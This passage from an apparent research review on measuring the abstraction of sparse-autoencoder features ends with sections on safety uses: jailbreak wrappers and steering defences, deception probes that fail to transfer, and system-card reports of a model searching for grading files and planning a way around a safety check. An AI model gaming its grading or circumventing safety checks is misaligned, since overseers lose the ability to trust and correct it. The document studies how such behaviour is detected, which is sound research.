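| One fixed limit (TopK) | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

In this comparison, the types that reconstruct activations better have fewer stable features. Longer training doesn't eliminate the instability, since about 8 percent of features in the main design were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

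The unstable features mostly responded to surface forms. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of their labels, compared with 11 percent for stable features, while "phrase" appeared in 4 percent of unstable features' labels and 32 percent of stable ones'. Abstract features may therefore be easier to find again, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to study them. However, unstable features were also active less than half as often, so rarity might explain part of the difference. A researcher who keeps only stable features will probably get a sample that is more abstract than the dictionary as a whole.

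The features an SAE learns also depend on how much data it is trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with versions trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion for matching features. For one common type of SAE, 2.2 percent of features matched after 5 million tokens and 28.9 percent after 50 million. For ReLU SAEs, the figures were 28.4 and 47.3 percent. Reconstruction came close to that of the full versions much earlier, so an SAE can reconstruct a network's activations accurately while its individual features are still changing.

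Even the number of features involved in a single fact depends on the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used a standard procedure to select the features needed to change which country Gemma-2-2B assigns to a city. They applied it to three dictionaries for the same layer, each with about 65,000 features. The procedure selected 12,900 features from the ReLU dictionary, 3,654 from the Matryoshka dictionary and 2,828 from the TopK dictionary.

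Leask and colleagues conclude that SAEs don't find canonical units, which they define as a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. They recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. This is awkward for a measure of generality, because the dictionary's size affects the result.

### Stable groups of unstable features

Two dictionaries can differ in every feature and still describe the same space. Any direction on a map is a combination of north and east, and also a combination of north-east and south-east. If a network represents several related concepts within a plane, one SAE may learn one pair of directions that spans the plane, and another SAE may learn a different pair.

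Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also accounted well for the unstable features of other dictionaries. An experiment with artificial data shows how this can happen. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but each feature from the plane had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing.

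This is a good reason not to dismiss unstable features as noise, but it doesn't justify measuring them individually. The shared region is also large enough to hold many unrelated concepts. In GPT-2, the unstable features effectively spanned about 60 percent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 percent for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

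A feature's score can be no more stable than the feature itself. Lin and colleagues ranked features in Gemma-2-2B by contextual reach and found the rankings fairly consistent across kinds of text, but they ranked the same features each time. If a second dictionary contained only 30 percent of those features, the other 70 percent would have no second score to compare with the first.

A score can still be useful to a team that keeps using one dictionary. To support claims about the network itself, researchers could train several dictionaries and score only the features that recur. They could also compare whole distributions, since the share of features with high contextual reach might be the same in two dictionaries that have few features in common. A third option is to score a group of features together. Lin and colleagues also computed FNL for entire layers, and the same method would work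 for the region that a set of unstable features spans.

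## Do the measures agree with one another?

If abstraction is one property, a feature with high contextual reach should usually have high surface invariance and generality too. But two measures can also agree because they share a procedure, as may happen with people's ratings of concreteness and specificity. Psychologists distinguish these explanations by measuring several properties with several methods and comparing the correlations.

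### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) introduced this design. Suppose a coach tests people's strength and endurance in a gym and also asks them to rate themselves on both. The table gives invented correlations between the four scores, with reliabilities in parentheses.

| | Strength, tested | Endurance, tested | Strength, self-rated | Endurance, self-rated |
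|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength, tested | (0.90) | | | |
| Endurance, tested | 0.30 | (0.85) | | |
| Strength, self-rated | 0.55 | 0.15 | (0.80) | |
| Endurance, self-rated | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | (0.75) |

Scores from the two methods correlate at 0.55 for strength and 0.50 for endurance. Campbell and Fiske require these correlations to be clearly above zero, as evidence of convergent validity. They should also exceed the correlations between scores that share neither property nor method, here 0.15 and 0.20. A harder requirement is that they exceed the correlations between different properties measured by the same method, here 0.30 and 0.45. The invented data meet this requirement, but only narrowly for self-ratings, probably because confident people rate themselves highly on everything. Campbell and Fiske call this kind of influence method variance. Their last requirement, which needs at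 least three properties, is that the properties most closely related under one method are also the most closely related under the others.

In real data, different measures of the same trait often agree less than measures of different traits made with the same method. In a 1934 study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, schoolchildren's ratings of their peers' courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings may have mostly measured how much the children liked each other.

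Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum, with reliability as agreement between very similar ways of measuring a property and validity as agreement between very different ways. A high correlation between two measures is therefore better evidence of validity when their procedures have little in common.

### Ten comparisons, one of them direct

Applying the matrix to features requires deciding what counts as a property and what as a method. If abstraction is one property, contextual reach and surface invariance are two methods and should agree closely. If they are separate properties, very close agreement would be a problem. Campbell and Fiske met the same ambiguity in old data on social intelligence. Three tests of it, which involved memory, comprehension and vocabulary, correlated less with one another than with tests of general mental alertness, so social intelligence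 didn't look like a separate trait. But when Campbell and Fiske treated comprehension and vocabulary as the traits instead, the same correlations gave some support for those two traits.

The next table treats five senses or indicators of abstraction as separate properties and shows what evidence there is for each pair.

| | Abstract label | Generality | Surface invariance | Contextual reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
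| Generality | indirect | | | |
| Surface invariance | indirect | indirect | | |
| Contextual reach | examples | none | correlations | |
| Cross-context alignment | none | none | none | none |

No published study appears to have scored the same features on all five measures. Direct correlations are available for only one of the ten pairs of measures, and the indirect evidence is weak.

The closest result on whether generality and surface invariance agree comes from Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They had a language model write ten new texts similar to those that activate a feature, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new texts that activated it. Across 2,061 features in Gemma-2-2B, the correlation between sensitivity and how often a feature is active was −0.06. But frequency is a crude measure of generality, and sensitivity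 doesn't quite measure surface invariance. In their watermelon example, the new texts also contain the word "watermelon", so a feature that detects only the word could get a perfect score. They also excluded features that were often inactive on short snippets, with only ten tokens on either side of the activating one, which probably removed many features with long contextual reach.

Tian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between a feature's sensitivity and how well its label predicts its activation. The second measure reflects the label's accuracy, not how abstract it sounds. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* reports that more specific features generally have more accurate labels, but this finding has the same limitation.

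Karne's study of Serbian scripts comes closer to comparing abstract labels with surface invariance. It excluded features whose labels described surface form, but including them made no detectable difference to how often features were inactive on other versions of a sentence. If labels were a good guide to surface invariance, we would expect those features to be inactive more often. But every feature in the comparison had already been active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which left less variation for the labels to predict.

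### Contextual reach and surface invariance

The direct correlations come from Lin and colleagues, who compared FNL with both tests of surface invariance in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. For token injection, they used the 100 candidate reasoning features that Ma and colleagues' method selects in a layer. A negative correlation means that features with higher FNL respond less to inserted words.

| Layer | Correlation of FNL with effect of inserted words | Pairs ordered correctly | Average FNL, token-driven | Average FNL, context-dependent |
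|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.41 | 81% | 4.03 bits | 4.57 bits |
| 11 | −0.42 | 77% | 4.13 bits | 4.59 bits |
| 12 | −0.46 | 84% | 4.19 bits | 4.71 bits |
| 19 | −0.39 | 73% | 4.38 bits | 4.68 bits |

The third column is the chance that a randomly chosen context-dependent feature has a higher FNL than a randomly chosen token-driven one. Guessing would give 50 percent. These percentages look better than the correlations because they leave out the two middle classes, which contain 33 of the 100 features in layer 19. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a correlation of −0.46 would mean that in about 66 percent of pairs of candidates, the one with the higher FNL would be less responsive to inserted words.

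FNL also had a correlation of 0.27 with robustness to paraphrase, across 96 features. By the same calculation, the feature with higher FNL would be more robust in about 59 percent of pairs. The ranking by one measure accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in the ranking by the other, compared with 15 to 21 percent for token injection. With so few features, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.07 to 0.45, so the correlation is probably positive but might be tiny.

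Correlations of this size aren't unusual in psychology. In 1959, Campbell and Fiske presented a set of personality ratings as typical of the best validity in the field at the time. For four of the best traits, people's self-ratings correlated with their teammates' ratings at 0.31 to 0.46. But those traits also passed a demanding test of discriminant validity, which involved far more comparisons than FNL has had. Each trait's correlation exceeded nearly all of its 42 comparison values.

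One comparison is between FNL and ReasonScore, which another research group devised to find reasoning features by measuring how strongly they activate on a list of words typical of reasoning. Across 98 features, the two measures had a correlation of −0.21. Lin and colleagues describe them as close to unrelated and take this as evidence that FNL isn't simply a count of such words. That is reasonable, but −0.21 is almost as far from zero as the 0.27 that counts as evidence of agreement, and the confidence intervals for the two correlations are too wide to tell which relation is stronger. A negative correlation could even count as convergent evidence, since features that respond to particular words should have low reach. Researchers should state beforehand which correlations they expect to be high, low or negative to avoid this ambiguity.

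Lin and colleagues also compared how often features are active on reasoning text and on ordinary chat. The 212 features that were active at least 100 times as often on reasoning text had an average FNL of 5.56 bits, compared with 5.05 for the whole dictionary. This is equivalent to about 47 equally influential positions instead of 33. But a feature could be active almost only on reasoning text because it responds to one characteristic phrase, so this difference is not direct evidence about abstraction.

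The 100 candidates in the same layer suggest the opposite relation, since both the token-driven and the context-dependent ones average below 5.05 bits. The two analyses may have used different texts, which would shift the scores. If the difference is real, whether "reasoning features" have unusually high reach depends on how researchers select them.

### Similar labels with different reach

Lin and colleagues compared FNL with labels by taking six features and finding, for each, the ten features with the most similar labels. They measured similarity with a separate model that turns each label into a list of numbers. In every group, FNL spread across most of its range. For example, the feature labelled as quality, reliability or suitability has a median FNL of 1.50 bits, while the three features with the most similar labels have medians of 3.93, 4.07 and 4.52. The three features with the most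 similar directions have medians of 1.55, 1.40 and 1.53.

Any measure based on labels must give two features with the same label the same score, so it can't explain any difference in their FNL. Five of the six starting features, together with the three nearest neighbours of each, give a rough idea of how much labels could explain. Grouping these 20 features by label accounts for about 17 percent of the variance in median FNL, while random groups of four would account for about 21 percent on average. Grouping by direction accounts for about 86 percent. These are small samples around features chosen to span the range, and the labels within a group are similar rather than identical, but the results give no sign that a label predicts contextual reach.

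Lin and colleagues explain such mismatches with their "beauty" example, in which a feature for the word and a feature for a described scene could have the same label. On this account, FNL detects a real difference that is not reflected in the labels.

The explanation is plausible, but the disagreement between labels and FNL doesn't show which one measures abstraction correctly. As a third measure, researchers could test both features on a passage that describes sunlight breaking over a valley without mentioning beauty, and on a sentence about a beauty salon's opening hours. If the high-FNL feature is active only on the valley passage and the low-FNL feature only on the salon sentence, that would support FNL. The correlation of 0.27 with paraphrase robustness suggests that such cases are only slightly more common than the reverse.

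### How much agreement could error hide?

Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. As with FNL's agreement between corpora, we can correct for this by dividing the correlation by $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose FNL has a reliability of 0.8 and paraphrase robustness has one of 0.6. The correlation of 0.27 then becomes $0.27/\sqrt{0.48}$, or about 0.39. Both reliabilities are hypothetical, though 0.8 is close to the ceiling of 0.76 that Lin and colleagues found in a middle layer of the related model Llama-3-8B. For the corrected correlation to reach 0.8, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.34. Measures that noisy would be of little use for individual features, even if the underlying properties were closely related.

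The correction also can't remove systematic errors. If the language model that writes the paraphrases tends to lose subtle content, features for subtle content will look less robust no matter how many paraphrases the researchers collect.

Restricted range may also have lowered the correlations. Height, for instance, predicts performance less well among professional basketball players than in the general population, because nearly all the players are tall. The features in these comparisons came from the 100 in a layer that best distinguished reasoning from other text, and all were from one model. Suppose FNL varied $u$ times as much in the whole dictionary as among these features. If the researchers had selected features by FNL itself, and the relation were linear, the correlation in the dictionary would be

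$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

With $r = 0.27$, this gives 0.39 for $u = 1.5$ and 0.49 for $u = 2$.

Selection can also produce a correlation that doesn't exist in the whole dictionary. A feature could become a candidate because it responds to words like "wait" or because it draws on a long stretch of mathematical argument. Candidates that lack one of these qualities would be more likely to have the other, so the two could be negatively correlated among candidates even if they were unrelated overall. Only a random sample of features can show whether selection raised or lowered the correlations. Campbell and Fiske warn that restricting some traits more than others is an especially serious hazard, and choosing features by how they respond to reasoning text could easily restrict the measures unequally.

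### How much of the agreement is built in?

Another weakness of the correlation with token injection is that the two procedures partly measure the same thing. If one word is enough to activate a feature, that word will usually have most of the influence on the feature's activation, which lowers FNL. Inserting the word elsewhere will usually activate the feature too. The correlation of −0.46 therefore shows that a gradient-based method and an insertion-based method largely agree about which features depend on a few tokens. This agreement is useful, particularly because FNL takes much less compute, but it is closer to the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum than it first appears.

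Robustness to paraphrase seems more independent, because the test rewrites the whole text. But the score subtracts the activation that remains after shuffling the tokens. A feature for a single word can stay active after shuffling, which lowers its score, and it will also have a low FNL. Some of the 0.27 correlation may come from the shuffled texts instead of the paraphrases. Reporting the correlation of FNL with each part of the score separately would show whether it does.

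Measures that share a method can agree closely without providing much evidence of validity. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) devised 23 measures of features, calculated only from the weights of the network and the SAE. They chose three, partly because these were only moderately correlated. All three depend on which tokens a feature's direction makes more likely, and their average correlations were still between 0.53 and 0.69, higher than any that Lin and colleagues found between FNL and the tests of surface invariance.

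Liu and Deng call a feature "semantic" if, among other things, its top tokens are mostly variants of the same expression, such as "http", "HTTP" and "https". Ma and colleagues would probably call many such features token-driven. Comparing studies by their terminology could therefore lead someone to mistake a measure of one end of the abstraction scale for a measure of the other.

### One factor, several factors or a composite

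Three statistical models could describe how the measures are related. The simplest assumes one common factor. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses this kind of latent factor model to express convergent and discriminant validity for tests of what models can do. Applied to features, it says that the score of feature $i$ on measure $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

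Here $\theta_i$ is the abstraction of feature $i$, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly measure $j$ reflects it, and the error $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything else that affects the score. If all scores have the same scale and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between any two measures is the product of their $\lambda$ values.

This model can be tested with four measures. If we split them into two pairs and multiply the two pairs' correlations, the product should be the same however we pair them. For example, if their $\lambda$ values are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the first two measures have a correlation of 0.56 and the last two 0.30, which gives a product of 0.168. Pairing the first measure with the third and the second with the fourth gives correlations of 0.48 and 0.35, and their product is also 0.168. If the last two measures instead had a correlation of 0.60, the products would differ, so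 those two measures would share something besides the common factor. With only three measures, one factor can fit almost any set of positive correlations, so Lin and colleagues' comparison of FNL with two measures of surface invariance can't test the model.

The second model has several correlated factors, such as one for surface invariance and one for contextual reach. It predicts high correlations between measures of the same factor and lower ones between measures of different factors. Psychologists often describe human abilities this way. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* describes a theory in which reasoning, working memory and other broad abilities are distinct, but a general factor, often interpreted as general intelligence, explains why they correlate. Similarly, features could have several kinds of abstraction linked by a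 weaker general tendency.

In the third model, abstraction is a composite that researchers define by choosing and weighting its indicators. In a consumer price index, for example, the prices of bread and rent both count, but they don't need to rise together. The same theory of human abilities treats each broad ability as a weighted composite of narrower tasks. A composite doesn't imply any particular correlation among its indicators, so low correlations can't refute it. But researchers have to justify the weights, and adding an indicator changes what the score means. Two features could also get the same score for different reasons, one because it has high reach and the other because it survives translation.

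The published correlations are compatible with all three models. Changing how researchers train dictionaries could provide a different kind of evidence. If there is one common factor, a change that makes features more abstract should raise scores on every good measure of abstraction. *Beyond Token Scale* compares SAEs trained on single tokens with SAEs trained on activations averaged over longer passages. Training on averages raised the share of features that a language model judged high-level from 17.2 to 34.8 percent. It also raised the detection of backtracking in texts without words like "wait" from under 5 percent to 66 percent.

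Another design in that study was trained to predict the average activation of the neighbouring passage. Its features were the most likely to stay active from one passage to the next, and it was the best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words. Which design scores best therefore depends on the measure. This is weak evidence against a single factor underlying the measures, because the study compares only five types of dictionary and some of its measures are less closely related to abstraction than others. We also can't infer from differences between dictionaries how the measures correlate among the features in one dictionary.

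### A study that would fill the matrix

A full test would measure each property by at least two methods with as little in common as possible, for example:

| Property | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Low concreteness | People rate the theme of the activating texts | A language model rates the label |
| Generality | A judge picks the broadest and narrowest themes from sets of four | Number of narrower features in a nested dictionary |
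| Surface invariance | Activation that remains after paraphrase | Activation that remains after translation |
| Contextual reach | FNL | Shortest preceding text that preserves the activation |
| Cross-context alignment | Accuracy of the feature as a classifier in several contexts | Similarity of the concept's directions in those contexts |

These ten scores give 45 correlations. Five compare two methods for measuring the same property, and the other 40 compare different properties. The last row would work only when researchers can name a feature's concept well enough to find examples with and without it.

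*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's criteria to 56 benchmarks. It tested whether model rankings agree more closely across benchmarks for the same concept than across benchmarks for different concepts. Marsh and colleagues extend the criteria to latent correlations, which estimate how the properties themselves are related after allowing for measurement error.

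The features should be a random sample from several models, with enough from each layer to check whether the correlations only reflect depth. With a sample of 1,000, the confidence interval around a correlation of 0.27 would narrow to about 0.21–0.33. Scoring each feature on two separate halves of its texts would replace the hypothetical reliabilities with measured ones. Including a property that nobody considers abstraction, such as how often a feature is active, would help test whether that property explains the correlations.

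Different language models should write the paraphrases, label the features and judge the texts. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of automatic labels, warns that its results may exaggerate how stable label scores are when the labels are reworded, because the model that rewords the labels and the one that scores them share biases. In the matrix, such shared biases would appear as unexpectedly high correlations between different properties measured with the same language model.

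Once the researchers correct for unreliability, the 40 correlations between different properties should be nearly as high as the five between methods for the same property if abstraction is a single property, and clearly lower if it is several. Repeating the measurements on conversations, code and other languages would also test the relational view. Testing a composite would require also measuring an outcome it is supposed to predict, such as whether a feature that detects deception in one kind of conversation also detects it in another.

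## What happens when safety work uses these measures?

An active "deception" feature is evidence that a model is deceiving somebody only if the feature responds to more than the word "lie", the layout of the prompt or a position in the text. Even a feature for the idea of deception could be active because the model is processing a spy novel. Claims about what a model represents therefore depend on ruling out simpler explanations, and measures of abstraction could help with that.

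### Features that defended a model against jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Many jailbreaks surround the request with other text, called a wrapper. The CC-Delta method selects SAE features for countering these jailbreaks. It runs a model on the same harmful requests with and without a wrapper, then picks the features whose activations on the request's own tokens differ most. Steering with these features makes the model resist more attacks, including attacks that use a type of wrapper not used in the selection.

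Lin and colleagues reproduced the method on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and computed the FNL of the 25 features it selected. Twenty-one of them scored zero and were active almost exclusively on the first token of the unwrapped request, but not on the same token inside a wrapper. These findings cast doubt on the natural conclusion that wrappers hide harmful intent from the model and that steering makes the model recognize it again.

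FNL is always zero at the first position, so simply counting where each feature was active would have shown the same thing. The position alone rules out the natural conclusion, because at the first token the model can't yet identify the request. CC-Delta can easily select such features because a wrapper also moves the request away from the start of the text. Since both versions contain the same harmful request, the method would miss any feature that detected the harm equally well in both.

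Lin and colleagues then steered the model with each group of features separately. The table shows the share of 404 harmful requests that the model resisted.

| Steering | Strength | Requests in the new wrapper | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.511 | 0.963 |
| All 25 features | 3.19 | 0.887 | 0.963 |
| 21 positional features | 2.04 | 0.911 | 0.915 |
| 4 content features | 2.40 | 0.504 | 0.954 |
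| Random direction | 2.04 | 0.630 | 0.943 |
| Random direction | 3.19 | 0.775 | 0.966 |

The positional features clearly give control over the model's behaviour. Steering with them raised the defence rate by 40 percentage points, compared with 12 for a random direction of the same size, while the content-dependent features had no benefit. But the model also resisted about 19 fewer of the plain requests. Steering with all 25 features avoided this loss, but a random direction of that larger size produced about 70 percent of the improvement.

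The experiment shows much less about why the defence works. The positional features might make the model treat a wrapped request as though it came at the start of a conversation, but this is speculation, and Lin and colleagues leave a full explanation to future work. Researchers could repeat the selection with harmless requests. If the same 21 features turned up, those features would have little to do with harm. Researchers could also put harmless text before the plain requests, so that both the plain and wrapped versions began later in the text.

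### Steering with high-nonlocality features

Lin and colleagues also tested whether FNL could identify features worth steering. They took the 20 percent of a dictionary's features with the highest FNL, about 13,000 features, and amplified them all slightly while the DeepSeek model worked on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500. They did the same with the lowest 20 percent and with random groups of equal size. For two other models, they used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

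| Model and test | Unsteered | High FNL | Low FNL | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, MATH-500 | 0.865 | 0.911 | 0.903 | 0.901 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20, MMLU-Pro | 0.440 | 0.424 | 0.388 | 0.437 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20, fewer features amplified more strongly | 0.440 | 0.407 | 0.083 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 9, MMLU-Pro | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.740 | 0.743 |

The high-FNL group improved most on MATH-500, by 4.6 points, but random features also produced a 3.6-point improvement. The 90 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from zero to about two points. On 120 MMLU-Pro questions, the same DeepSeek model did better with random features (0.608) than with high-FNL ones (0.567). Lin and colleagues point out that the unsteered DeepSeek model's output sometimes degenerates, while the other two models' output does not. Much of the improvement may therefore come from preventing this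 degeneration, which many different interventions might do.

Steering brought no clear improvement in Gemma or Qwen. But in Gemma, amplifying low-FNL features did far more damage than amplifying high-FNL ones, and also more than amplifying control features chosen for their strong activations. FNL may therefore be more useful for deciding which features to leave alone than for finding ones that improve reasoning. Lin and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and don't claim that FNL reliably predicts the effect of steering.

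### Do detectors of harm and deception generalize?

Most detectors of harm and deception are probes, and researchers can test them on examples unlike those used in training. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. The probes were at least 98.8 percent accurate on new prompts from the collections used in training. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful prompts, they detected between 0 and 43 percent of the prompts.

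To test what the probes had learned, the team replaced the prompts' harmful content but kept their sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes wrongly flagged 63 to 92 percent of these harmless questions. When the team rephrased them, accuracy mostly returned to over 90 percent. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process.

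These probes evidently relied on phrasing and vocabulary, but the model may still represent harm. A simple classifier based on counts of words and short phrases also exceeded 95 percent accuracy on most of the original collections, so training gave little advantage to probes that used anything deeper than wording.

Deception probes often have similar problems. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on one set of lies and tested them on four others. The table shows their results for a standard linear probe on a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The scores are AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher deception score than a randomly chosen honest answer, so random guessing would score 0.5.

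| Type of lie | Probe 20% of the way through the network | Probe 66% of the way through |
|---|---|---|
| About itself, such as claiming to be human | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Wrong answers to questions in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 |

A score of 0.14 is much worse than guessing, because the probe ranks lies as more honest than honest answers 86 percent of the time. The team also asked the model whether its last answer was deceptive, and trained a new probe on activations from that follow-up, using examples of the same type of lie. The scores rose to between 0.75 and 1.00, so the information was available in some form, but the original probes didn't detect it.

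Automatic labels can be misleading here too. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) examined SAE features while models lied in a game. Features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. A feature that tracks deception as a topic wouldn't necessarily be active when a model deceives somebody without mentioning deception.

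Some detectors do generalize. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that Llama-3.1-70B produced on instruction with lies it produced spontaneously. A probe trained on the spontaneous lies detected the instructed ones with 98 percent balanced accuracy, which gives honest and deceptive answers equal weight. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 89 percent on spontaneous ones. But a probe trained to tell fabrications from omissions in instructed lies recognized only 16 percent of spontaneous fabrications, so a detector can transfer for a broad distinction but fail for a narrower one.

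*Rift* (2026) reports even wider transfer. A probe trained on a Qwen model detected deception in two other model families, and deception probes also transferred between prompt formats and languages. Different models' activations aren't directly comparable, so the study described each activation by its similarity to 48 shared reference points. Lengthening the honest prompts to match the prompts that elicited lies ruled out prompt length as the explanation for the transfer between languages. The probe may still partly detect that a prompt calls for a lie, so these results are weaker evidence about lies that models tell spontaneously.

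### Which measures predicted transfer?

Depth in the network was a poor predictor of how well probes detected lies. In the Mistral model, moving to a later layer improved detection of two types of lie, made it much worse for a third and hardly changed it for the fourth. Moustafa and colleagues also found that probes on SAE features performed about as well as probes on ordinary activations, so using the SAE didn't solve the problem.

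Cross-context alignment did much better. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logic and fiction. The probes transferred well between these but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on two unusual kinds of lie. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, a prompt asked for false statements, so a true statement went against what the user expected. For each pair of datasets, the team compared the two probes' directions, $\mathbf{w}_A$ and $\mathbf{w}_B$:

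$$\cos_\Sigma(\mathbf{w}_A, \mathbf{w}_B) = \frac{\mathbf{w}_A^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_B}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_A^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_A}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{w}_B^\top \Sigma\, \mathbf{w}_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in the test data, so directions in which the activations barely vary contribute little to the measure. This measure explained 98 percent of the variance in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine. The result fits Yang and colleagues' theory, in which better alignment means fewer errors.

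The 98 percent figure is less remarkable than it looks, however. The numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test examples, so the whole expression is the correlation between those scores. If probe B was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, any probe with similar scores must also do well. Training probe B also requires labelled examples from that domain, and anyone who has those can test probe A directly, so the measure is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

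A language model can judge generality without data from the new domain. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios. They split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and had a language model describe each one from the texts at its two extremes. A judge then rated how well each component would generalize, on a scale from 1 to 10. The highest score given was 6. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that scored 6 in two separate runs and trained a new probe on only those.

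The AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on lies about insider trading. The best selection the researchers could find using the test data reached 0.929, so the judge's ratings closed 78 percent of the gap. On sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, the AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25 percent of the gap to the best selection. A third test was uninformative because the original probe already did well.

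This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether judged abstraction predicts generalization, and the results are encouraging. Selecting the 19 components with the most variance didn't work nearly as well. But the experiment used one model and one training set, and the judge rated whether a direction would transfer for deception, which isn't quite the same as how abstract it is. None of these studies compared a detector's transfer with its FNL, so it is unclear whether contextual reach would also predict transfer.

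### Features in published safety assessments

Developers already use features with abstract labels when they assess their models. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's safety tests, lists SAE features among the company's "practical tools for investigating model behavior". Anthropic also used features to monitor Claude Mythos Preview during training, according to that model's April 2026 system card. An automated pipeline identified features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and distress by comparing pairs of contrasting texts. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the top 1 percent relative to a calibration set.

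Anthropic then discarded groups of transcripts in which the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. This addresses the spy novel problem. In one of the remaining cases, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched for files that revealed how its work would be graded. In a separate investigation of overly aggressive actions, Anthropic found that features for evasion and secrecy were active while the model planned a way around a safety check, although the text didn't mention concealment or evasion.

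The second case is evidence that the features aren't simple word detectors, but they could still be detecting a style of code that often appears in discussions of hacking. One test would be to give the model similar code that has a legitimate purpose. Anthropic interprets the features fairly carefully, as tracking that the model is circumventing a check but not whether the model considers this wrong.

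Anthropic also found that steering with features related to rule-breaking made destructive actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, perhaps because drawing attention to a violation can make the model more cautious. In a different investigation, a method that translates activations into sentences suggested that the model was thinking about how its work would be graded, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for this. It suspects that the dictionary may have been too small to contain one.

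Later system cards also rely on evidence from inside the model. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses indicate that Claude Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive. Supporting this claim requires much stronger evidence than flagging a transcript for human review does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes analyses of the model's internals when discussing how reliable its alignment assessment is. Correct labels become more important as assessments depend more on such analyses.

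### The costs of two errors

Safety teams can mistakenly trust a shallow feature or discard a useful one. The harm from either mistake depends on what they use the feature for.

| Use | Trusting a shallow feature | Discarding a useful feature |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Missed cases in new formats and false alarms on harmless text | Losing a cheap filter |
| Auditing | A false claim about what the model represents | Missing a sign of a real problem |
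| Steering | A defence that fails or has side effects in new situations | Losing an intervention that works |

A detector used for monitoring needs to perform well on the conversations it will encounter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) finds that probes are a cost-effective way to detect misuse, whereas using a second language model of similar capability could double the cost of running a system. But probes trained on short texts failed on long ones. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that extending its probes to other types of harm would require suitable training data and tests for each. A team might skip those tests if a probe seems to represent harm in general.

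Rejecting every feature with a dubious label would also be wasteful. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a detector built from 1,598 SAE features whose labels contained words such as "lie" or "deceit". Some of these features were probably shallow, but the detector caught most lies in the type of data the study used, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. Catching more than 99 percent of lies raised that rate to over 10 percent.

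The difference is large when lies are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are lies. At the stricter setting, the detector raises about 100 false alarms and catches more than 50 lies, so at least a third of the flagged answers are lies. At the more sensitive setting, it catches 99 lies but raises about 10,000 false alarms. A shallow feature may be good enough to choose which answers to send to a system that uses more compute, but not to block answers automatically.

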